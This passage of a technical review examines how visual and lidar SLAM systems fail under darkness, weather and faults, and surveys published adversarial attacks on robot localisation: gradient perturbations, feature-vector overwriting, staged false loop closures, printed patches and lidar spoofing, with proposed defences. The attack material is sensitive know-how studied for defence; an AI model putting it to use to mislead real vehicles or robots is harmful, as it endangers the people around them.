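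*Why does Deep Learning Improve Visual SLAM?* (Cioffi and Scaramuzza, 2026) describes the rules behind this difference. In its set-up, ORB-SLAM3 stops frame-to-frame tracking when fewer than seven matches fit the estimated camera motion. It then tries to match the image to a keyframe, and if that also fails, it marks tracking as lost. DPVO and DROID-SLAM start each new pose by assuming that the camera keeps its velocity, and they output that predicted pose if the images add no information.

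A declared loss of tracking is often easier to handle than an unreported error. Suppose the corridor robot also has a visual tracker as precise as its object detector. If the tracker reports that it is lost, its term drops out of the sum of squares and the robot can still estimate its position to about half a metre. If the tracker is 1 m off and reports no problem, it moves the estimate by almost a metre, just as the false match with the window did. Slow drift can shift the estimate like this many times, because each new mismatch is small enough to pass the gate. Thomas and colleagues add that a declared loss can trigger relocalisation or a switch to another sensor, whereas a smooth but wrong path reaches the planner without a warning.

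DPVO and DROID-SLAM compute a confidence for each match, but they use it only to weight the matches against one another. It isn't trained to estimate the probability that the whole path is right. *The SLAM Confidence Trap* (2026) attributes this kind of gap to the field's habit of judging systems by benchmark accuracy, which gives designers little reason to make a system estimate its own reliability.

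Stopping also has drawbacks. A drone that loses its position in flight cannot simply park, and a path with 1% drift is more useful than none. Classical systems can also drift without reporting a failure. On the clean images of KITTI sequence 01, ORB-SLAM2 returned a path with an error of 518 m, which Thomas and colleagues count as a valid run. *Deep Patch Visual SLAM* (Lipson, Teed and Deng, 2024) lists ORB-SLAM2 as having failed on the same sequence.

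### How much of the drift comes from the damage

The learned systems, DROID-SLAM and DPVO, have errors of about 100 m on sequence 00 even with clean images, so an error above 100 m is not by itself a sign of severe damage. Lipson and colleagues list clean-image errors of 92.1 m for DROID-SLAM and 113.2 m for DPVO, compared with 8.3 m for ORB-SLAM2. Under the simulated rain of Thomas and colleagues, DPVO's error was between 125.5 and 129.2 m, and DROID-SLAM's was 111.9 m at the lightest level and 87.9 m at the heaviest. If the two studies used comparable settings, rain added 12 to 16 m to DPVO's error and at most about 20 m to DROID-SLAM's.

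The large errors on clean images come mostly from scale drift, in which a single-camera system's estimate of the world's size slowly changes over a drive of several kilometres. DPVO has no loop closure to correct this. DROID-SLAM looks for loops among keyframes that are close together in its own position estimate, so it can miss a loop when scale drift has placed the two ends far apart. ORB-SLAM2 finds loops by appearance, which still works when the estimated positions are wrong.

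The study is therefore good evidence that the learned systems keep running without giving a warning, but weak evidence of how much error bad weather adds.

### Complete paths from black images

*NOCTIF3R* (Chauhan, Abhang and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test of whether an estimated path contains any information. It compared the path's error with the error from always guessing the centre of the true path. A run counts as a silent failure if the system returns poses for at least 75% of the frames but its error is at least 75% of the constant guess's error. The test images were still photographs of three scenes with simulated sensor noise added, and the table covers the three darkest levels of each scene.

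| System | Tracked | Silent failure | Little or no path |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORB-SLAM3 and DSO (classical), each | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| DROID-SLAM | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| DPV-SLAM (DPVO with loop closure) | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| EC3R-SLAM | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| NOCTIF3R | 3 | 0 | 6 |

The researchers' own system, NOCTIF3R, returns a pose only if enough pixels match. This requirement prevented silent failures, but NOCTIF3R tracked fewer of the nine cases than DPV-SLAM or EC3R-SLAM. It also rarely recovers once it loses tracking.

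They also recorded video on a robot that walked across a dark warehouse and back. In the darkest recording, 86.5% of the 1,178 frames were completely black, but DROID-SLAM and DPV-SLAM still returned a pose for every frame. DROID-SLAM's estimated path ended within 4% of its length from where it started. The real path also ended near its start, so checking whether the robot had returned to its starting point would not have exposed the error.

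*Confidently Lost* (Rajule, Neelamagam and Bera, 2026) traced one such failure to its cause in MASt3R-SLAM, which is built on the MASt3R network mentioned earlier. For a pair of images, the network predicts the 3D position of each pixel from both views, and the system accepts a match when the two predictions agree to within 10 cm. Agreement is evidence of a correct match in good light, but in near-darkness the network produces much the same false geometry for both images, so its predictions agree whatever the camera is pointing at. A pair of dark images gave 93.5% agreement, and two images of pure noise gave 93.6%.

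The system adds a keyframe only when the share of matched pixels falls below a third. On one dark sequence of 1,605 frames, this happened so rarely that the system kept seven keyframes, while reporting a normal frame rate and no errors. The same inflated statistic also distorts relocalisation, which accepts a candidate place when the share of confident matches is above 30%. On another dark sequence, the system accepted 497 of 543 candidates.

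Rajule and colleagues checked the accepted matches against the true camera positions. In the dark sequences, 97 to 100% of them were more than five pixels from the line on which a correct match must lie. The figure for randomly shuffled pixels was 97 to 98%, so the matches were no better than chance. The usual evaluation can also hide this failure, because a trajectory error computed from seven keyframes does not account for the missing rest of the walk.

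Brightening the images first left none of six dark sequences with a usable path, compared with two for the unmodified images at the best setting. This is because brightening amplifies noise into patterns that look like structure. Network weights adapted to low light gave a usable number of keyframes on five of the six sequences, but with errors of 0.9 to 1.6 m, and almost all the accepted matches were still wrong. Sometimes the failure is detected. On images from a walking robot's camera in a dark room, MASt3R-SLAM detected that it had lost tracking and tried to relocalise 539 times, succeeding twice.

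### The type of damage changes the ranking

Thomas and colleagues also compared two learned systems, DPVO and DROID-SLAM, and found that which one coped better depended on how they damaged the images. DPVO had the lower error in 30 of 43 comparisons with pixel-only damage. DROID-SLAM had the lower error in all 33 comparisons with distance-aware damage and in 14 of 15 with combined damage. An engineer who tested only the simplest kind, pixel-only damage, would therefore have chosen DPVO.

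One possible reason is that fog and rain hide distant surfaces more than near ones, whereas a uniform change of brightness affects the whole image equally. DROID-SLAM's dense matching may find enough usable regions in the parts that remain visible, and its joint refinement can spread out local errors. This is a conjecture, because the experiments did not test the system with and without these components.

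Alternatively, distance-aware damage may simply preserve the two systems' ranking on the undamaged route, where Lipson and colleagues found DROID-SLAM's error to be 21 m lower than DPVO's. In that case, the pixel-only result is the one that needs explaining. Thomas and colleagues also shortened some of the damaged sequences by leaving out frames, which makes tracking harder by itself and could have affected the results for one type of damage more than another.

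The 33 wins are also weaker evidence than 33 independent trials. They all come from the same drive, with one run per setting, so a single bend where DPVO's scale drifts could decide every comparison.

Thomas and colleagues tested whether the ranking holds in real weather, using four recordings from 4Seasons, a driving dataset that covers different seasons and lighting. They used one recording as a reference and paired each of the other three with a combined effect on KITTI. The table shows which system had the lower error and by how much, with the synthetic results averaged over the five severity levels.

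| Real recording | Synthetic counterpart | Synthetic result | Real result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy afternoon | Rain and contrast | DROID-SLAM by 18.0 m | DROID-SLAM by 16.4 m |
| Winter morning | Fog and contrast | DROID-SLAM by 2.3 m | DROID-SLAM by 5.2 m |
| Cloudy evening | Brightness and contrast | DROID-SLAM by 5.5 m | DPVO by 10.9 m |

DROID-SLAM did better in all three synthetic tests and on two of the three real recordings, so the synthetic ranking held in two of three cases. Random guessing would match at least two of the three real results half the time. The close agreement for rain is probably a coincidence, because the routes and cameras differ.

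Thomas and colleagues attribute the evening mismatch to effects that a uniform change of brightness leaves out, such as headlights, automatic exposure, sensor noise and blur. But DPVO did better at every severity in the simplest tests, which changed brightness and contrast separately, so those tests would have predicted the evening result correctly.

Research on semantic segmentation has found a similar pattern. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared networks on street scenes and found that average performance under synthetic corruption correlates highly with performance in real bad conditions. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) examined individual effects and found a strong correlation for snow but weak correlations for brightness and fog. SLAM performance is probably harder to predict, because an error in one image changes the map that the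 system uses for the next image.

Real recordings also contain difficulties that these effects leave out. *ROVER* (2024), a dataset that a robot recorded outdoors over several seasons, includes dense vegetation and low light. Most of the classical and learned systems tested on it did poorly in both conditions.

### Searching for the point of failure

*SLAM Adversarial Lab* (Hefny, Dantu and Ko, 2026) presents a test framework that sets severity in physical units, such as millimetres of rain per hour or metres of visibility. An operator could use these units to decide when to stop a vehicle, which isn't possible with a severity of "3 out of 5". Despite its name, the framework simulates weather and faults rather than deliberate attacks.

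Its fog model needs the distance $d$ to the surface behind each pixel, which comes from a depth sensor, a stereo pair or a depth network. For a visibility of $V$ metres, the brightness of the pixel becomes

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}, \qquad \beta = \frac{3.912}{V},$$

where $J$ is its brightness in clear air and $A$ is the brightness of the fog. The factor $t$ is the share of the surface's light that gets through. The constant 3.912 is the natural logarithm of 50, so at a distance of $V$ only 2% gets through. At 24 m visibility, a wall 10 m away keeps 20% of its contrast and one 20 m away keeps 4%. At 21 m visibility, those shares are 16% and 2.4%.

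The framework uses bisection to find where a system fails. The user sets a range and a limit on the error, and the framework tests both ends of the range. If one end passes and the other fails, it tests the midpoint, which replaces whichever end had the same result. It repeats this until the range is narrow enough.

Hefny and colleagues applied the search to ORB-SLAM3 on a KITTI drive. They used an image-translation network to turn the drive into a night scene, then added fog. The search range was 10 to 200 m, the error limit 1.5 m and the target interval 5 m. If midpoints are rounded down, the search tests the two ends of the range and then 105, 57, 33, 21, 27 and 24 m. This makes eight trials, the same number they report, whereas a step-by-step sweep would have taken 37.

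The error rose from 0.304 m at 24 m visibility to 28.255 m at 21 m. The images change only slightly between these two settings, so the jump must come from how the system responds to them. A likely cause is that ORB-SLAM3 accepts a corner only if its contrast exceeds a threshold, and it needs a minimum number of matches to keep tracking. In the main sweep, the error was 30 m at 20 m visibility and the system failed at 10 m, so this classical system also has a range of visibility in which it returns a badly wrong path.

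The threshold is less precise than it appears. Each error is an average of three runs, so one very bad run could account for most of the 28 m. The drive lasts only 200 frames, or about 20 seconds, and the threshold could differ on another street, where surfaces would be at other distances. Bisection also assumes that the system passes on one side of a single boundary and fails on the other. That assumption may not hold, since DROID-SLAM's error under simulated rain was lower at the heaviest level than at the lightest.

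In the same search, Photo-SLAM, a system that builds photorealistic maps, still worked with an error of 0.219 m when 45% of the frames in an indoor recording were dropped at random, but it failed at 47%.

### Seven systems, but few fair comparisons

Hefny and colleagues tested seven systems, but only three on each dataset. The table gives the errors in metres on the KITTI drive at the most severe setting of each effect. S3PO-GS and GigaSLAM are learned systems that represent the scene as a cloud of soft 3D blobs.

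| | ORB-SLAM3 (stereo) | S3PO-GS (one camera) | GigaSLAM (one camera) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.13 | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| Rain, 200 mm/h | 0.17 | 1.35 | 0.79 |
| Dirty lens | 0.13 | 1.46 | 0.28 |
| Rain and dirty lens | 0.19 | 3.76 | 1.05 |
| Rain and motion blur | 0.36 | 3.51 | 8.19 |
| Night and fog, 10 m visibility | failed | 8.54 | 3.15 |

Combined effects can add more error than the sum of what each adds alone. For S3PO-GS, rain alone added 0.26 m of error and dirt alone 0.37 m, but together they added 2.7 m. In the last row, as in the study by Thomas and colleagues, the classical system failed outright and the learned ones returned paths that were metres off.

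ORB-SLAM3 had two cameras while the learned systems had one, so its low errors in the other rows do not show that hand-designed features cope better with rain. *ORB-SLAM2* (2016) found that its stereo version avoided the scale drift of the single-camera version and completed a KITTI sequence on which that version had failed.

Indoors, Hefny and colleagues simulated a cracked lens on a short desk sequence. The error rose from 1.0 to 17.1 cm for ORB-SLAM3, run with a depth camera, and from 1.7 to 8.8 cm for MASt3R-SLAM, run with one ordinary camera. DROID-SLAM's error barely changed, from 11.4 to 10.9 cm, but Lipson and colleagues list an error of 1.2 cm for it on the same sequence without the crack. Something in the newer set-up probably made the clean result about ten times worse, and an error that large could hide the effect of the crack. In another indoor test, Bruno, Colombini and Givigi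 (2024), in *QueensCAMP*, found that simulated faults such as lens dirt, condensation and wrong exposure could degrade both ORB-SLAM2 and the learned system TartanVO.

### Where learned features do better

Hefny and colleagues also tested feature points on their own, comparing the hand-designed ORB with SuperPoint, a learned detector, by how many consecutive frames each could follow a point. In clear weather on KITTI, ORB averaged 8.2 frames and SuperPoint 7.9. ORB still averaged 8.1 frames at 50 mm of rain per hour, but at 200 mm its matching failed completely, while SuperPoint still averaged 5.2 frames. SuperPoint also kept working under the most severe video compression, where ORB failed.

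In the same simulated downpour, the complete ORB-SLAM3 system, which uses ORB features, finished with an error of 17 cm, so the feature test doesn't show that a robot using ORB features would have been lost. That test ran in different software and didn't measure poses. Track length is also a doubtful measure of quality. On a dirty lens, ORB's average track grew from 106 to 121 frames while the number of matched points fell from 207 to 115, probably because the dirt covered the weaker points.

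Cioffi and Scaramuzza provide stronger evidence because they changed only the matching inside one system. They replaced the ORB matching in single-camera ORB-SLAM3 with DROID-SLAM's network, and in a second version they also weighted the matches by the network's confidence. On seven simulated sequences with fast motion and poor light, the original completed two and both modified versions completed all seven.

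On ten real flights with a racing drone, the original ORB-SLAM3 completed four, the version with learned matching five, and the version with learned weights all ten. The last version's average error was 0.63 m, compared with 1.08 m for DPV-SLAM and 2.87 m for DROID-SLAM. For two of the flights, the researchers scored all the systems only up to a point where the camera had dropped two frames. At that gap, every version of ORB-SLAM3, including those with learned matching, reported that it had lost tracking, while DROID-SLAM and the other fully learned systems continued by assuming constant velocity. Learned matching can therefore make tracking more robust without removing the check that reports a loss.

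## Attack experiments on features, place recognition and sensors

An *adversarial perturbation* is a change to an input or a scene that an attacker chooses for the harm it does, unlike the untargeted degradation caused by fog or blur. The attacker can also choose when to make the change, for example when a robot has drifted far enough for a false match to pass its gate. The published experiments differ mainly in what the attacker can alter: data already inside the robot's computer, the numbers a network computes from that data, objects in the scene, or the light that reaches a sensor.

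### Images altered inside the computer

The simplest standard attack on a neural network is the fast gradient sign method. For an image $x$ with true label $y$ and a network with loss $J$, the altered image is

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big).$$

The attack moves each pixel value up or down by $\epsilon$, in whichever direction increases the network's loss. This requires the gradient, so the attacker needs access to the network. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms*, Gkeka, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a perturbation computed on one network would also disrupt a SLAM system that uses another. They computed perturbations on a network that classifies photographs and fed the altered images to GCN-SLAM, which combines learned feature points with the back end of ORB-SLAM2. The table gives their results on five TUM sequences with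 $\epsilon = 0.10$, which is a tenth of the full brightness range if brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual.

| Sequence | Error before | Error after | Untracked before | Untracked after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 0.16 m | 0.63 m | 0% | 38.5% |
| 360 | 0.21 m | 0.39 m | 0% | 75.8% |
| Floor | 0.33 m | 0.47 m | 14.0% | 26.8% |
| Desk 2 | 0.04 m | 0.07 m | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Desk | 0.02 m | 0.04 m | 0% | 0% |

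Gkeka and colleagues think the desk sequences were more robust because they have small camera movements and many objects in view. They scored each untracked frame using the last tracked pose, so part of the 0.63 m error in the room comes from a frozen pose, which a robot could at least detect as out of date. At half the attack strength, the system tracked every frame, but the error in the room still reached 0.52 m. This result is more worrying because nothing signalled a failure.

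Tripling the strength to 0.30 barely changed the share of lost frames in the room, which rose from 38.5 to 39.1%. Tracking apparently broke at one difficult point and never recovered. Perturbing only the 39% of frames that followed an unusually slow one produced an error of 0.61 m, almost the same effect as perturbing every frame. Chance also seems to play a large part. When Gkeka and colleagues perturbed only the regions around detected objects, the second desk sequence lost 92% of its frames at the weakest setting and none at the next two.

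They report no runs with random noise of the same size, so the experiment can't show that the gradient mattered. Several of their findings suggest that it may not have. Perturbations from three different classifiers had very similar effects. In a variant that pushed each image towards a chosen wrong label, using the same label for every image made the attack weaker than using random ones. Their own explanation is that the noise differs from frame to frame, moves the feature points and creates false ones on flat surfaces, but random noise would do this too. In tests by Thomas and colleagues, simulated Gaussian noise was enough to stop ORB-SLAM2, which uses hand-designed features. An easy and suitable control would be to keep $\epsilon$ the same and choose each sign at random.

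Gkeka and colleagues also perturbed the depth images, and the system then failed to track any frames. The back end uses the depth of each feature point to place it in space, so false depths distort the map from the start. A complete failure like this is easy to notice. Smaller depth errors that let tracking continue could do more harm, but the experiment produced no such case.

### What a random control can show

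In *SLACK*, Kumar, Vattikonda and colleagues (2025) included the missing kind of control when they tested an attack on lidar, a sensor that measures distances by timing laser pulses. They assumed an attacker with full access to the scanner's data. A generative network added a small share of false points to each scan, placed to resemble moving objects. Its training did not use the position error. As controls, they removed the same number of points at random, or displaced that many random points by a similar amount. The table shows the absolute trajectory error in metres for Cartographer, a lidar SLAM system, on six of their ten KITTI routes.

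| Route | No attack | Random removal | Random displacement | SLACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 05 | 7.7 | 7.2 | 13.3 | 40.5 |
| 09 | 11.9 | 12.2 | 31.0 | 221.7 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 5.1 | 48.6 | 109.0 |
| 06 | 5.3 | 127.6 | 144.3 | 142.5 |
| 02 | 139.4 | 153.0 | 166.4 | 167.2 |
| 08 | 196.5 | 197.0 | 191.6 | 194.6 |

On the first three routes, the placement of the points clearly mattered. On five of the ten, including the last three in the table, the error from the attack was within 5% of the error from random displacement. Cartographer was so fragile on route 06 that deleting random points increased the error nearly as much as the attack, which raised it from 5 to 143 m. Without the controls, that increase would look like the attack's greatest success.

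Kumar and colleagues suggest that loop closures protected routes 02 and 08. But the system was already more than 100 m off on both without any attack, so it had little accuracy to lose. The error on route 04 also barely changed, from 103 to 109 m, even though they list that route among those with at most one loop closure.

### Do perturbations carry over to other networks?

Gkeka and colleagues also ran their altered images through DXSLAM, which uses a different learned feature detector. At $\epsilon = 0.10$, it lost 98.5% of the frames in the 360 sequence, compared with 9.3% with clean images. This would suggest that perturbations transfer easily, but DXSLAM was unstable even without them. It lost 51.7% of the frames in the room sequence with clean images, and only 15.8% at $\epsilon = 0.05$.

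Malone, Claxton and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation*. They used the same gradient method on MixVPR, a place recognition network, then gave the altered images to three other such networks. The images came from a drive through Oxford, and a match counted as correct if it was within 3 m.

| Network | Correct matches, original images | Correct matches, altered images |
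|---|---|---|
| MixVPR (source of the perturbations) | 86.2% | 24.5% |
| NetVLAD | 68.0% | 45.6% |
| SALAD | 84.8% | 67.9% |
| AP-GeM | 71.1% | 60.2% |

MixVPR lost 62 percentage points and the others lost 11 to 22. Malone and colleagues conclude that these perturbations may transfer less well in place recognition than in classification. They gave the attack an advantage by computing the gradient from each image's true location. An attacker who has to guess which network a robot runs would therefore probably cause smaller losses than these.

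### Changing the numbers after the network

Malone and colleagues also tested an attack that overwrites part of the vector a place-recognition network computes from an image. They used three networks and recordings from an office and a campus, and took the mapped place with the nearest vector as the robot's location. Overwriting 40% of the entries with random values had little effect. Replacing the same share with values from another place's stored vector did far more damage, and often put the robot's estimated position far from the true one.

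The reason follows from the distances. Let $m$ be the squared distance between the current vector and the stored vector of the correct place, and $D$ the squared distance from either of them to the stored vector of some wrong place. If the attacker replaces a randomly chosen share $a$ of the entries with values from the wrong place, the expected squared distances become

$$\text{correct place: } (1-a)\,m + a D, \qquad \text{wrong place: } (1-a)\,D .$$

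The wrong place is nearer once $a > (D-m)/(2D-m)$. For a perfect match ($m=0$), the attacker has to replace more than half of the entries. If poor light or a new viewpoint has raised $m$ to half of $D$, replacing more than a third is enough. Replacing entries with random values adds about the same amount to both distances, so the correct place normally stays nearer.

This fits two further observations. When attack types were chosen at random, the error rose sharply once the altered share reached 40 to 50%. Copying values, which deliberately creates perceptual aliasing, did more harm in the office, where repetitive corridors already cause some aliasing and make $D$ small for many pairs of places.

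Li and Shang (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation*, attacked a compressed form of such vectors. To save memory, a robot can use product quantisation, which in their main set-up splits a vector of 4,096 numbers into eight parts. For each part $f^{(l)}$, the system stores only the index of the nearest of 256 typical patterns $c_k^{(l)}$:

$$b^{(l)} = \arg\min_{k}\, \lVert f^{(l)} - c_k^{(l)} \rVert^2 .$$

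Eight indices of 8 bits each make a 64-bit code. A small change in the image usually doesn't change the code, but one that pushes a part across the boundary between two patterns replaces that part's whole index. The attacker in this study knows the network and the patterns, and looks for image changes of at most 8/255 that cross such boundaries.

On street images from Pittsburgh, with one of the paper's networks, the attack cut the share of correct first matches from 87.5% to 54.8% with 64-bit codes and from 81.7% to 36.9% with 16-bit codes. (The paper's text gives the 36.9% for 32-bit codes, but its table lists 47.1% for those.) A general-purpose attack was weaker, leaving 65.4% correct with 64-bit codes. Longer codes reduced the damage but did not prevent it. None of the comparison attacks was random noise, so it is again unknown how much of the drop noise alone would cause.

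Li and Shang then tested the attack outdoors on a ground robot and a drone. Each robot compared ten camera images a second with 500 stored ones. The researchers' software inserted a precomputed perturbation into the localisation pipeline once a second. Over six routes, the error measured against GPS was smallest without an attack and largest with the strongest variant.

The robots were real, but the attack was digital, because a program on the robot's own computer added the perturbation. The robots took the matched image's location directly as their position, whereas a SLAM system would have had odometry to compare it with, and nine unaltered images for every altered one. The test therefore shows that the matching fails on a moving robot, but not how much of the error would remain after a SLAM back end processed the match.

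### How accurate an attack detector has to be

A robot could defend itself by rejecting images that look manipulated. To find out how reliable such a detector would need to be, Malone and colleagues simulated detectors of different accuracy. In their scenario, a robot can drive fast or slowly, and an attacker alters 10% of its images at one speed and 70% at the other. The safer speed changes along the route, and the robot does not know where. Speed stands in for anything the robot could vary, such as its route or its sensors. The robot ignores position fixes that trigger an alarm. After ten alarms, it tries each speed for ten images and continues at the one with fewer alarms.

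The table shows the mean position error along the route, in metres, averaged over 100 random arrangements.

| | No detector | Catches 50%, false alarms 50% | Catches 75%, false alarms 25% | Catches 95%, false alarms 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-GeM, office | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| NetVLAD, office | 1.35 | 1.40 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| SALAD, office | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| AP-GeM, campus | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
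| NetVLAD, campus | 1.44 | 1.41 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| SALAD, campus | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

A detector roughly halves the mean error if it catches three quarters of the attacks and wrongly flags a quarter of the normal images. A detector that is right half the time does not reduce the error, because its alarms are no better than random guesses.

A mediocre detector like this helps because the robot counts alarms over several images. With 75% detection and 25% false alarms, ten images trigger six alarms on average at the dangerous speed and three at the safe one. Comparing the two counts identifies the safer speed about nine times in ten. With 60% detection and 40% false alarms, the averages are 5.4 and 4.2, and the comparison identifies the safer speed only about seven times in ten.

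This calculation, like the simulation, assumes independent mistakes, and counting alarms would not correct a persistent mistake. At the safe speed, three quarters of the alarms are false, and with no attacker present, false alarms would make the robot discard a quarter of its good position fixes.

For SLAM, the largest error may matter more than the mean, because a false loop closure stays in the map, while a robot that only follows a route can recover from one bad fix at the next image. In the office, the largest error for AP-GeM was 34.7 m both without a detector and with the best one.

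### Making two places look alike

An attacker can cause a false loop closure without access to the robot's computer. Changing the surroundings so that a new place resembles one already on the map may be enough. Copied objects need about the same relative size and arrangement in both places to pass the geometric check that normally follows image comparison.

Xu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a systematic review of sensor spoofing against robotic vehicles, caused a false loop closure in ORB-SLAM2 in simulation. They chose a T-junction and a stretch of straight road from a KITTI city drive, moved a few small, richly textured objects from one scene to the other, and added matching patches to both. This gave 34 pairs of matched points, which met the system's requirements. When the simulated vehicle reached the junction, ORB-SLAM2 reported a loop closure and moved the vehicle's estimated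 position to the straight road.

The effect on the map can be much larger than the edit. Suppose two places on a straight road are 300 one-metre steps apart, and a false closure links them as the same place. If nothing else constrains the path, the optimiser spreads the 300 m discrepancy over all the steps and shrinks each to a few millimetres. A back end that tests closures against odometry might reject this one, since the discrepancy is more than 170 standard deviations at the odometry noise of 10 cm per step assumed earlier.

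The demonstration consists of one pair of places, and Xu and colleagues give no success rate. They acknowledge that physical experiments and more measurements are needed. Some independent support comes from an earlier attack on ORB-SLAM, described by Malone and colleagues, in which one highly textured patch, added digitally or physically, was highly effective at creating false loop closures.

Xu and colleagues also consider the opposite attack, in which visual clutter at a familiar place stops the system from recognising it. They judge this attack easy but did not test it. A missed loop closure should usually do less damage than a false one.

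### Patches on walls and screens

Visual odometry can also go wrong without any false match to a distant place. In *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues (2022) designed printed patterns to mislead TartanVO, a network that estimates camera motion from pairs of images. They optimised each pattern to maximise the error in total displacement over a flight instead of the error between two frames, so one pattern has to push the estimates in a consistent direction from many viewpoints.

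The attack uses a fixed pattern on a wall to exploit what the network has learned about how images change with motion. Geometrically, the pattern is an ordinary static landmark. Its points move across the image exactly as the camera's motion predicts, and a classical system that matched them correctly would gain accuracy from them.

In a simulated city, the pattern filled a 30 m square on the side of a building and covered about 22% of the image. The flights were 10 m long. Random patterns had little effect, while optimised ones substantially increased the error, including on flights from starting points not used in the optimisation. The comparison with random patterns, which Gkeka and colleagues lacked, is good evidence that the pattern's content mattered.

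Nemcovsky and colleagues also let the estimate steer a simulated drone over ten flights of 45 m, so that each error changed the camera's next view. The drone's estimated path again deviated from the true one. They then flew a real drone towards a screen in an indoor arena and found a comparable vulnerability. These flights averaged only about 1.6 m, and the researchers added the pattern to the recorded video digitally, correcting for lighting. In all the tests, they gave the network the true distance travelled between frames, which removed scale as a source of error.

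Zhang and Mori's *DAP* targets classical visual odometry based on feature points. Their patch shows content moving in a fixed direction, and in simulation it caused serious errors in the estimated path. The patch misleads the system in the same way as the sliding box described earlier, and a class mask would remove it only if the mask's list of classes included screens.

### False returns for a lidar

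The strongest physical evidence comes from lidar. A laser beside the road can send false pulses into the sensor, adding points that do not exist or hiding real ones. Many lidar systems find their position by shifting and rotating each new scan until it best fits the previous scans or a map. This step, called scan matching, needs no neural network, but a false alignment causes an error in the pose estimate just as a false landmark match does.

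Scan matching is only as stable as its weakest direction. Let $J_i$ describe how the misfit of point $i$ changes with the pose. The matrix

$$H = \sum_i J_i^{\top} J_i$$

then measures how firmly the scan fixes the pose, and the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue is the direction it fixes least. In a long, smooth corridor this is the direction along the corridor, where perhaps only the end wall and a few door frames supply any information. If those few points all lie within the roughly 80° that a spoofer can alter, the attacker controls the position estimate in that direction. In a square with buildings on every side, the remaining points keep it in place.

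In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a vulnerability score and used it to choose the spoofer's position. In simulation, the chosen position caused errors of 11 to 14 m, compared with about 1 m for random positions. However, attacking at the ten highest-scoring points along the route caused errors of only about 0.4 m, so a high score alone was not enough to produce a large error.

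They then built the device and attacked a moving ground vehicle outdoors. The table shows how far the estimated path moved.

| | KISS-ICP | A-LOAM | hdl_localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding real points | 8.4 m | 6.1 m | 4.2 m |
| Adding a false wall | 4.8 m | 4.1 m | 2.8 m |

The researchers cite 0.29 m as the deviation at which a car on a local road touches the lane line, so all six errors are large. Two conditions limit how far these results apply elsewhere: all three systems used lidar alone, and the researchers capped the sensor's range at 50 m. They did this to vary the vulnerability along the course, but the cap also removed distant structures that might have steadied the position estimate. However, the reported figures leave out any error along the direction of travel, because the researchers measured each error to the nearest point of the unattacked path.

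In the simulation, adding a wall did more damage than hiding points, but in the field the order was reversed. Nagata and colleagues attribute this to timing problems, which limited them to altering 8 to 10 of the sensor's 32 layers.

They suggested that an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, might make such attacks harder. The follow-up, *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026), shows that adding one is not enough. It tested three systems in surroundings rich in structure, and two of them, FAST-LIO2 and GLIM, combine lidar with inertial measurements. On average, a static false wall caused an error of at least 3 m in 23% of simulated attacks, and a better-shaped wall that moved towards and away from the sensor did so in 87%.

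Scan matching ignores pairs of points that are farther apart than a set limit, called the gate, so the moving wall has no effect if it jumps too far between scans. The error was largest when the wall moved just under this limit between scans, and halving the limit halved the most harmful speed. A tighter gate therefore limits the damage from each scan, but the attacker can still accumulate small shifts that stay within it.

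In a real indoor test with a 16-layer lidar, the attack succeeded in nearly 100% of runs on all three systems. Each figure comes from 100 runs of the software with different random seeds on recorded data, so it measures the software's consistency more than the attack's success across different buildings. The attack requires a known scan pattern, and newer lidars that randomise the timing of their pulses may resist it.

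As a defence, Nagata and colleagues compare the direction and speed of the lidar estimate with those from inertial sensors alone. If they disagree too much, the system discards the lidar estimate, continues on inertial data and restarts SLAM after the attack. In simulation, 96% of the alarms were correct and the check caught 97% of the spoofing errors. The defence works better than FAST-LIO2, which has the same inertial data but combines them with the lidar scans, so false scans corrupt the joint estimate. The check targets abrupt errors, and an attack that shifts the estimate more slowly might stay below the threshold. Nagata and colleagues also note that the defence's weights are hard to choose for an unknown route.

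### Attacks on labels

Very few experiments attack an object's label and then measure the effect on the robot's estimated pose. Xu and colleagues reviewed 71 papers on sensor spoofing published up to 2022. In their classification, every attack that alters a vehicle's estimated position works through GPS, while the camera attacks alter detected objects, lanes or velocity. Research on misread signs or undetected pedestrians mostly examines whether the vehicle brakes or turns, not whether its map and position estimate shift.

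In the closest experiment, Gkeka and colleagues perturbed only the regions around detected objects. At a strength of 0.10, the error in the room sequence was 0.62 m, nearly the same as with the whole image perturbed, although these regions covered about a quarter of the pixels in the frames that had them. In the other four sequences, the error stayed within 1 cm of its normal value. But GCN-SLAM does not use object labels, so the perturbation acted through the feature points.

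The earlier corridor example gives a rough idea of what a successful label attack could do. A sticker that reliably made the classifier label the door as a window would raise the share of false matches from 7% to 56%, and voting over several views would not help.

In systems that mask people, if clothing hid its wearer from the detector in every frame, the effect should be about the same as switching the mask off, which raised the error from 2.6 to 65.5 cm in one test by Soares and colleagues. Both estimates assume that the attack works from every angle and distance at which the robot sees the object, which is the hardest part to achieve in the physical world.

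### Digital and physical evidence

An attacker who can rewrite camera images or feature vectors inside a robot could probably also overwrite its position estimate, and would have little need for subtle perturbations. The digital experiments are more useful as stress tests. They can show that a small input change breaks a system, but not how likely anyone is to produce that change from outside the robot.

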